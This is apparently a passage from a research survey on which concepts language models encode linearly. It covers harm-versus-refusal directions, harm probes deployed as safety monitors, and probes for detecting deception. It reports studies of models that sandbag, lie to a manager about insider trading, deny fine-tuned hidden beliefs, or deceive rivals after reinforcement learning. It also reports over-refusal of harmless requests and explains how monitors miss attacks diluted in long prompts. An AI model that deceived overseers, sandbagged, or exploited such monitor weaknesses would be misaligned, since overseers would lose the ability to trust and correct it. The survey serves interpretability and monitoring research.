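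Steele and colleagues found their separation of belief and reality in base models from three families. These models needed a few worked examples in the prompt to answer questions about both reliably. Next-token training thus produced the mechanism, but did not make the models use it reliably when asked without examples. The ability to infer a belief from what a character saw appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters, although here too the measured threshold partly depends on how researchers prompt the model.

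Later training seems to affect how models encode beliefs as well as how they behave. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with model size and instruction training. Steele and colleagues found that instruction training made stated and inferred beliefs less interchangeable in Qwen2.5-7B. There is no comparable evidence for a model's own goals, because the grid experiments used only models that had already learned to reason and follow instructions.

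### Can the model put it into words?

A concept that a researcher can decode isn't necessarily one the model is ready to express. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 to find *verbalizable* representations, those that dispose a model to say a particular word. As Dimofte and colleagues describe it, the lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would change the final layer, averaged over many texts and positions. If *J* is the matrix of these average effects and *W* the model's output layer, the lens converts an activation *a* into probabilities for words:

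$$\text{lens}(a) = \text{softmax}(W J a).$$

(In practice, the model applies its usual rescaling before *W*.) Each word's score is a dot product between the activation and a fixed vector, up to a scale factor shared by all words. The lens is therefore a set of linear probes, one per word, whose weights come from the model instead of from labels. It applies the native readout to an earlier layer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that its readouts show what an activation disposes the model to say, not whether the model uses that information.

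Dimofte and colleagues compared the lens with trained probes on the next move in the grid.

| Reading the next move (guessing: 0.25) | Linear probe | J-lens alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 15 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, layer 27 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

So the move can be explicit where the J-lens barely detects it, even though the model could still put it into words. Dimofte and colleagues obtained the labels by cutting the reasoning short at each token and making the model name a move. "Verbalizable" in the sense of the J-lens is therefore narrower than "available for an answer". The lens may also pick up direction words for other reasons, since a model about to write "the wall on the left" may not have decided to go left.

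The lens was better at identifying which tokens to probe. Dimofte and colleagues chose the tokens in the comparison above using the total probability the lens gave to all direction words. The accuracy of linear probes for the goal's side rose from 0.60 in the tenth of tokens with the lowest totals to 0.91 in the tenth with the highest. The trend remained when they excluded direction words in the text and the tokens around them.

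Long-term intentions may be especially hard for the lens to detect. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens as a prediction of a few concepts that will soon appear in the output. The lens could therefore miss a plan that shapes a whole conversation without affecting the next few words.

The basic lens also reads only one token at a time, and many intentions take a phrase to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses the lens's top words to generate candidate phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. In paired conversations, "humour or irony" ranked much higher when a writer used a phrase sarcastically than when the writer used it sincerely. The method therefore put a difference in communicative intent into words without a probe fitted for it. In another example, the model gave the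 same answer to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but "contradiction between the statements" appeared only for the contradictory one.

These are selected examples, and the method often misses concepts. On 2,400 prompts that hinted at an unnamed concept, it ranked the right phrase in its top ten 37 percent of the time, averaged over five models. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the rate was at least 80 percent in every model. Most failures therefore occurred because the method didn't propose the right phrase, and the model may still be able to express an intention that is missing from the readout.

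## Is harm an explicit concept?

The word "harmful" can describe a topic, a request, a consequence or the kind of thing a model refuses, and a probe for one of these meanings may fail on the others. For example, the question "How do I kill this Python process?" contains the word "kill" but only asks how to stop a running program.

| Sense of harm | What the label records | For this question |
|---|---|---|
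| Topic | whether the text is about something dangerous | no, though "kill" sounds like it |
| Request | whether the user is asking for help in doing harm | no, judging by the words |
| Consequence | whether an answer would lead to harm | no on the user's own laptop, yes if an intruder is stopping a hospital's backups |
| Refusal | whether the model declines to answer | an overcautious model might |

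A laptop's owner and an intruder trying to get into it can ask the same question in the same words, so a probe given only the question can't distinguish the consequences of answering each of them. Most datasets label requests rather than consequences, and a probe fitted to those labels might detect an alarming topic or the model's inclination to refuse instead of harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal

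The influential paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) argued that one direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones they refused.

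A chat model's input ends with a few template tokens that mark where its reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template. At each position, they located a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and a cluster of harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model accepted tended to be closer to the refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to the accepted harmless requests at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

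Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so ordinary steering can't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Request | Without steering | Changing the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
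| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (after adding it) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (after subtracting it) | No |

The best evidence is the answer "Certainly" about the cake, because we would not expect a direction that merely triggered refusals to produce it. The last column is weaker evidence, because "No" is a word of refusal and the refusal direction may promote it whatever the question. When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may elicit only words of refusal, which is a shallower effect than a decision to decline.

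Fine-tuning offers another way to separate the two, since training a chat model on innocuous data can make it refuse less. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted linear probes for harmful requests on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two classes' scores were:

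$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score, harmful} - \text{mean score, harmless}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

In the 84 versions that complied with noticeably more harmful requests than before, the probe at the end of the request kept a median of 1.03 times its original *d′*. The probe at the end of the template kept only 0.38 times its original *d′*, compared with 0.87 in versions whose refusal rate stayed about the same. One fine-tuned model complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests, but the probe at the end of the request still separated them from harmless ones almost perfectly.

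The same split appears in a single request for tools to scrape email addresses. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, fine-tuning raised its score from 0.84 to 0.90 at the request's last token but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.01 at the end of the template. The fine-tuned model answered the request.

Part of the change at the template is not specific to harm. A probe for request length also lost separation there, though its losses tracked refusal much less closely. Cao and colleagues ran no interventions, so the shift at the template may cause the extra compliance or only accompany it.

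### Harm or the appearance of harm?

The near-perfect scores come from harmful and harmless requests that different people collected for different purposes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes trained on such data learn surface patterns. Their probes scored over 98 percent on held-out requests from the training datasets, but a classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well. The probes did much worse on harmful requests from other datasets. One for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5 percent to 29.0 and 41.7 percent on two new sets, and one for the 70-billion-parameter version fell to about half a percent.

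They also had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each request with something harmless, for example by changing instructions for making a weapon to instructions for making bread. In one typical case, a probe labelled only 20.6 percent of these harmless sentences correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the same sentences, the probe labelled 96.0 percent correctly, so it had evidently learned to recognise how the requests were worded.

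This is convincing evidence about those probes, but much weaker evidence about the models. Harm and phrasing went together in the training data, so training did not favor probes that detect harm over probes that detect phrasing. An accuracy of half a percent is also far below what guessing would give. It means the probe put nearly every new harmful request on the harmless side of its threshold, which can happen even if harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues themselves think the models understand harm, because the models classified requests correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time when asked directly. However, they asked only about the original datasets, where a model that reacted to alarming words would also do well.

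*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used better-matched prompts. XSTest, the dataset that includes the Python question, pairs it with an unsafe question that also contains "kill". Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and tested them on types of prompt missing from the training data. A second test used OR-Bench, whose prompts other authors wrote using a different method.

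| AUROC | Linear probes | Best classifier of the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, new types of prompt | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| OR-Bench, harmful or merely alarming | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |

The probes therefore respond to more than the words, but how much more depends on the test. At their default threshold, they flagged 59 to 81 percent of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones that sound harmful, and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. With a threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts, they caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's harmful prompts.

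Where the probe reads matters as well. On requests from unfamiliar sources, Cao and colleagues' two probes made opposite mistakes.

| Share of requests flagged (%) | Harmful | Harmless but alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the request | 27–51 | 1–6 |
| Probe at the end of the template | 97–99 | 47–83 |

The probe at the template responds to anything the model is likely to refuse. The probe at the request is more selective, but it misses 49 to 73 percent of the harmful requests because its threshold doesn't transfer.

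Models may also represent harm along several directions, like "three" in the vision encoders. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. They seem to vary less between languages. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harm directions had an average cosine of 0.90 between English and Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The separation along these directions was modest. At best, the harmful and harmless averages were 0.95 standard deviations apart, which implies an AUROC of Φ(0.95/√2), or about 0.75, if the scores are normally distributed.

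The harmfulness of a request is partly explicit in language models. A single linear function recovers a good part of it on new kinds of prompts, but also responds to prompts that only look dangerous.

### What safety training adds

Tsatsos fitted the probes to base models, so next-token training must already make much of this readable. This fits the incentive argument, because text after a dangerous request presumably differs from text after a harmless one. New probes fitted to the instruction-trained versions scored only 0.02 to 0.05 higher. The base models' probes also worked on those versions without refitting, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 34 degrees.

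Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their instruction-trained versions. Each layer of a language model first adds an attention update, which draws on other tokens, and then an MLP update, which a small network computes from each token's vector separately. To measure how far an activation *h* favours refusal, they applied the model's own output layer to it and compared the scores *z* of a set *R* of refusing words and a set *C* of complying ones:

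$$\log\sum_{r\in R}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{z_c(h)}.$$

The amount of refusal an update writes is the change in this quantity across the update. After training, MLP updates wrote more refusal for harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, in all 18 pairs. The final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64 percent of the positive writing, up from 23 percent. But probes for harmfulness did not systematically improve.

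In the main comparison, Weng and colleagues read base models at the end of the plain prompt and trained models at the end of the chat template. This mismatch could create a difference by itself, but the increase persisted in all six pairs they tried when they gave both models the same input and read the same position. In six models that reason before answering, harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, while strong refusal writing appeared only at the start of the answer.

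Refusal also exists to some degree before safety training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that base models refuse some harmful instructions, and the 2024 study of refusal found the refusal direction in base models too. Safety training seems mostly to strengthen the link between the model's existing concept of harm and refusal.

### Harm probes in use

AI companies have begun to use such probes because they need almost no extra computation, as the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read and judged each prompt.

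| Error rate (%) | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

The 99.1 percent results from pooling, which here means averaging scores over the whole prompt. A 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/9,000 of the tokens averaged, so raising the score of each attack token by 90 would raise the average by only 0.01. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. A simpler version came from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which used probes to detect high-stakes conversations.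 That label has more to do with a conversation's consequences than with what the user requests.

The selected probe also passes each activation through a small nonlinear network, so its success doesn't show that the concept of an intended cyberattack is explicit. Referring the uncertain 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

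*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, in which a linear probe screens every exchange for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. Those rates are for the whole system, and a low rate is good only if the system still catches dangerous exchanges. The evidence that it does is that in over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

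Most of these monitors learn from one label per prompt or conversation, which does not distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) labelled each request, action and explanation separately. At a threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, their probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful pieces, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent. Some of the probe's lead probably comes from training on over a million labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels. The probe is also nonlinear and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so it can detect harm that is only implicit in the conversation.

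### A harmful pair of harmless parts

A meme can be harmful even when its picture and text are each harmless alone. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment by itself but becomes an insult when printed over a photograph of a skunk. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) built a benchmark around such cases by matching hateful memes with harmless ones that share the picture or the text. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 40 percent of the original test items are hateful only in combination, 10 percent contain a picture or text that is hateful by itself, 40 percent are the harmless memes matched to hateful ones, and 10 percent are unrelated harmless memes.

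A classifier that sees only the picture or only the text must give a meme the same score as the partner that shares that picture or text. A linear probe on the two vectors joined together can only add a score for the picture to a score for the text, but that is enough to separate one meme from its partners. If the skunk and the compliment each count 1 and everything else counts 0, a threshold of 1.5 picks out the hateful combination.

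The same probe would then raise the harm score of any meme containing a skunk or a compliment. Suppose a second hateful meme combines a different picture and text, and swapping the texts between the two memes makes both harmless. The two hateful memes then have the same total score as the two harmless ones, so no threshold separates them, for the same reason that no linear probe could tell whether the dog-and-sofa image showed a matching pair. The benchmark doesn't require such swaps, so its partner memes rule out classifiers that use only the picture or only the text more firmly than classifiers that add a score for each.

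Early models were poor at detecting hateful memes. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) cites 64.73 percent accuracy for the best methods of the time, well below human accuracy, on a test where half the items are hateful. That figure doesn't show how well current models perform, but such memes are still a difficult test of whether a model encodes harm. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of a caption about a "blast", which is harmless over a picture of friends at a concert and racist over a picture of a man in traditional dress.

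CLIP encodes the picture and the caption separately, so neither vector can contain the combination unless the caption is printed in the picture. CLIP's score does combine them, but it measures how well they match, and a picture of a skunk matches a remark about smell quite well. A vision-language model can combine both parts in the activation at its last token. To test whether hatefulness is explicit there, researchers could fit a linear probe to that activation, keeping each meme and its partners together in either the training or the test set so that the probe can't succeed by memorizing specific pictures, such as the skunk.

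## Is deception an explicit concept?

Suppose a language model working as a trading agent buys shares on a confidential tip, against company policy, and then denies to its manager that it had inside information. Calling this deception means claiming that the model believes it had the tip, says it didn't, and aims to make the manager believe the denial. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly define strategic deception as a systematic effort to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

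Even lying, which doesn't require an aim to mislead, is an XOR label. On a yes/no question, the model lies if it represents "yes" as true and answers "no", or the reverse. A linear probe can therefore detect lying only after the model has compared its answer with what it represents as true. In many datasets, deception occurs alongside several simpler concepts that need no such comparison, so a probe may detect one of them instead.

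| Simpler concept | Present without deception | Absent despite deception |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | an honest mistake | a literally true summary that leaves out a known risk |
| Instruction to lie | the model ignores it and tells the truth | the trading agent, if nobody told it to lie |
| Dishonest persona | a swindler in a short story | an ordinary assistant that hides its own error |

### Truth directions

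Researchers looked for truth in activations before they looked for deception. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that activations for true and false factual statements are linearly separable, and that a direction fitted to one set of statements also worked on some other sets. But truth probes could fail on negated versions of their training statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) credit Bürger and colleagues with the explanation that truth occupies two directions, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated.

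Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If the activation encodes both *t* and the product *tp*, a probe's score has the form

$$s = \alpha t + \beta t p = (\alpha + \beta p)\,t.$$

The score is (α + β)*t* on affirmative statements, so every mixture with the same sum does equally well on them. On negated statements it is (α − β)*t*, which ranks false statements above true ones if β is larger than α. Adding negated statements to the training data lets the probe separate the two directions.

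Ying and colleagues tested transfer more broadly. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they fitted a probe for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. Each probe worked on the other four kinds and on some existing tests of deception. But on two further kinds of lie, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55.

In one of these, the model changes its answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise prefers a different one. Some of these cases may not be lies, because the user's opinion could have changed which answer the model represents as true. In the other, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count *true* statements as the lies because the user expects false ones. The score of 0.55 on this set is far from both the near-0 score expected of a probe for literal truth and the near-1 score expected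 of a probe for honesty relative to the user's expectation.

They could also account for which probes transferred. For two probe directions *w*_A and *w*_B and test data with covariance Σ, they computed

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This formula explained 98 percent of the variance in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine, which gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions that hardly vary. The result is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe fitted to that kind of data separates it almost perfectly, so any probe with similar scores must also do well. The formula also can't be used to predict transfer to a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already fitted to that kind.

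### Probes fitted to an instruction to lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried to detect deception itself. They trained a probe on pairs of examples, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Both examples in a pair have the same reply, such as a statement about blue whales, but one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe predicts which prompt the model received. Training excludes the last five tokens of each reply, so the reply ends at a point like "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false.

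The label is therefore the instruction, one of the simpler concepts in the table. The probe attracted attention because it also worked in richer scenarios, including roleplay, deliberate underperformance on safety tests (sandbagging), and insider trading, where nobody had directly told the model to lie. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

A monitor also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs to flag about 1 percent of ordinary responses, and reported that the probe then caught 96 percent of the deceptive ones in the roleplay set. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reproduced that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe's score for a response is an average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary responses. When the threshold was set using each response's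 average score instead, recall fell to 73.2 percent. A likely reason is that some short responses have high averages but contribute few tokens to the pool. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so this correction doesn't change the ranking results.

Later tests suggest that the probe responds to settings that invite dishonesty. It often flags fiction and roleplay. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the probe flags the model's answer as a Boeing spokesperson, even though the model truthfully answers a question about known software faults. They also tested the probe on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they answer correctly elsewhere. On one part of MASK, the AUROC was 0.374 in Gemma 2 9B, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

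### Which examples are really deceptive?

A low score could also mean that the test labels are wrong. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) from models that lie because of a prompt or because of fine-tuning. Two established kinds of detector, including the instruction probe, scored near chance in many of its settings, but interpreting those scores requires knowing whether the models were lying.

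Smith and colleagues argue that researchers mostly lack examples they can label with confidence. They give three reasons, each with cases.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be just a learned response to a cue. For example, researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and the model could do this without trying to make Alice believe anything.

A model that lies in response to a MASK prompt may be writing fiction. In one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before it lied, much as a novelist would. Gemini models also rated most MASK prompts as far less plausible than prompts from real applications.

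The prompt may have changed what the model treats as true. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Checks have also found plain labelling errors. One part of Liars' Bench contains questions about dangerous biology and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. Its judgments differed from the key for 34 percent of the responses marked as lies and 13 percent of those marked honest, so some supposed lies may have been correct answers. The checking model makes mistakes too, but a detector shouldn't be expected to match such labels perfectly.

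To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hold a hidden belief, reason about it openly and deny it in the final answer. One model treats the user as a woman, chooses feminine verb forms when translating into French, and denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers compared these trained lies with lies that a prompt induced in the original models. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

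| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe's balanced accuracy exaggerates the loss. Its AUROC of 0.75 means the scores still partly separate lies from honest answers, but the threshold no longer fits. Fine-tuning isn't the main cause of its poor result, because the probe scored 0.50 when a prompt produced the same denials about gender. The probe on "did you lie?" still scored 0.85 with the prompt, so fine-tuning does seem to have weakened that probe.

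Asking the model whether it lied may create the information that the probe detects, as the question about the truck's blinkers may have done. Cooney and colleagues also chose between linear and nonlinear classifiers during tuning, so a good score in the table isn't always evidence of explicit encoding.

### Why a truth probe can score near zero

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the choice of training examples can produce a score below 0.5 while the truth stays readable. Researchers may therefore be wrong to conclude from such a score that a deceptive model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

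The experiment is a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be the model's ally or rival. A model that plays well tells an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. Each trial assigns new letters to the two answers, so the letter the model is about to write doesn't by itself reveal the bit.

Now fit a linear probe for the bit on ally trials only. On every one of these, the bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same. A probe for the bit and a probe for the expected answer would have identical training data, so they are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which gives

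$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A toy example shows how the truth score can reach zero. Suppose the activation has one coordinate for the bit, with values 1 or −1, and another for the expected answer, with values 3 or −3 because the answer accounts for more of the variance. A probe with a penalty on large weights puts most of its weight on the larger coordinate. It adds the first coordinate to three times the second when fitted on ally trials, but can use only the first when fitted on both kinds of trial with the bit as the label.

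| User | Bit | Activation | Score, fitted on allies | Score, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| ally | 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| rival | 1 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The ally probe is right for every ally and wrong for every rival, even though the bit always has its own coordinate. The same ambiguity arises with negated statements, where negation takes the place of the user's role.

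Jayabahu found this pattern in Gemma-2-9B after it was trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals every time. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

Aliasing makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. Ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that always gave rivals the same answer, regardless of the bit. For one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on ally trials but 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials. Testing them on additional honest examples would not have shown which one to trust.

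A score of 0.006 is therefore poor evidence that the truth is absent, because reversing the probe's sign would rank the rival trials almost perfectly. Even a score of 0.5 would show only that this probe had failed, as the Othello probes for black and white did. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the below-chance results on MASK or elsewhere. That claim would need separate tests.

The perfect score is also limited evidence, because the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may read a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe in an instructed Gemma-2-9B then stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But in a repeat of that test, the model deceived only 54.5 percent of the time,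 and reinforcement learning never produced a reliable deceiver in the harder version.

Reading the truth from a model is also different from detecting deception. In the basic game, a successful model lies exactly when the user is a rival, so a "lie probe" could score perfectly by detecting the word "rival". A monitor could instead read the bit and compare it with the model's visible answer, which would catch the lie even if the model had no explicit direction for lying. However, fitting the probe would still require labelled deceptive examples, and the comparison would miss deception by omission.

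### Helping probes transfer

If the relevant information is present but the probe has learned the wrong direction, better training examples or a smaller set of candidate directions should help.

Natarajan and colleagues changed the instructions, writing pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and rewording the honest and dishonest prompts. Across 2,000 probes in Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts in the replies explained 2.5 percent.

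Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted the directions a probe could use. They started with the 100 directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied most in roleplay scenarios. A language model described each direction from the examples at its two extremes and rated how well it would apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 directions with the top rating in two runs and fitted a probe to those alone.

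| Test (AUROC) | Ordinary probe | Improved probe | Chosen using the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Selected directions, insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Selected directions, sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper bound, because it uses labels that a monitor wouldn't have. For the instructions, this means the best type of deception was picked for each dataset after seeing the results. For example, instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the difficult part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues argue that one could make such choices in advance. Matching the probe to the type of deception helped, but not reliably, on synthetic data where the type was known. The matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected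 by chance, and beat the ordinary probe in 12.

The results for the selected directions are more encouraging on insider trading, since the method used no examples from the target scenario. The ordinary probe performed poorly with the same information. On sandbagging, most of the gap remained. Both results come from one model and one source of training data.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character, found the main directions in which the characters differed, and described each new response by its position along the first three. Probes on these three numbers transferred better than probes on full activations for most pairs of deception datasets, but sometimes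 did worse when training and test examples came from the same dataset. Because the deceptive characters mainly withhold or frame information, while many of the test examples are outright lies, the transfer is moderately good evidence that different ways of misleading someone share a component.

### One direction or many?

Other evidence also supports a shared component. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes for six types of deception, including evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, gave similar scores to the same responses, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Probes for harmless behaviour, such as joking, formed a separate group. Ying and colleagues' joint probe worked on every kind of truth and lie they tested, including the two on which the separate probes had failed.

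The joint probe is weaker evidence for a general representation of lying than it seems, because it could work without one. Suppose a model marks factual lies along one direction and sycophantic lies along another at right angles to it. The sum of the two directions gives a single linear function that detects both. The joint probe was accurate on new examples, but only of the kinds of lie it had been fitted on. A harder test is to fit the probe without one kind of lie and check whether it detects that kind.

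Some probes reported to transfer perfectly may not be detecting lying. *Rift* (2026) fitted a probe to lies about geography in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and separated lies from honest answers in science and history without error. But all the lies followed the same template, and the probe may have detected that instead of lying. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers, and found that probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than guessing. Accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent in models above 7 billion parameters and exceeded 90 percent in versions trained to reason.

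Boxo and colleagues also removed one probe direction after another and found between 20 and nearly 100 that carried information about deception. Each direction is a way to predict the deception label, sometimes through correlated features such as style, so the count doesn't mean that a model has 100 concepts of deception. Ying and colleagues' version of the procedure is more informative because, after removing the directions shared between kinds of truth, they still found directions that worked on one kind and were close to chance on the others.

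Steering Llama-3.1-8B along those narrower directions also raised the log-probability of right answers to factual questions, relative to wrong ones, by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and a test on factual questions favours directions fitted to facts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that the best direction for detecting deception is not always the best for controlling it. In Jayabahu's game, the direction that best revealed the bit in the instructed Gemma model was the weaker one for changing its answers.

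A model might also deceive without any internal feature common to its deceptions. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program can find each one by searching through moves, without a component that represents "discovered attack". An observer would see a consistent strategy, but a probe might not detect a feature shared across positions.

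On this evidence, models often explicitly encode instructed lying and the truth of simple statements. Kinds of deception partly overlap, enough to help a probe transfer but not enough for one linear function to work reliably on new kinds. By the definition used here, deception in general hasn't been shown to be explicit.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Mahadik and Skapars cite a hypothesis that next-token prediction teaches models to infer what kind of person is writing and to predict true or false statements accordingly. Ying and colleagues' results from base models support part of this hypothesis. Probes fitted to other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Pretraining therefore produced some of the overlap between how the models represent sycophantic lies and other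 kinds of falsehood, and later training reduced it.

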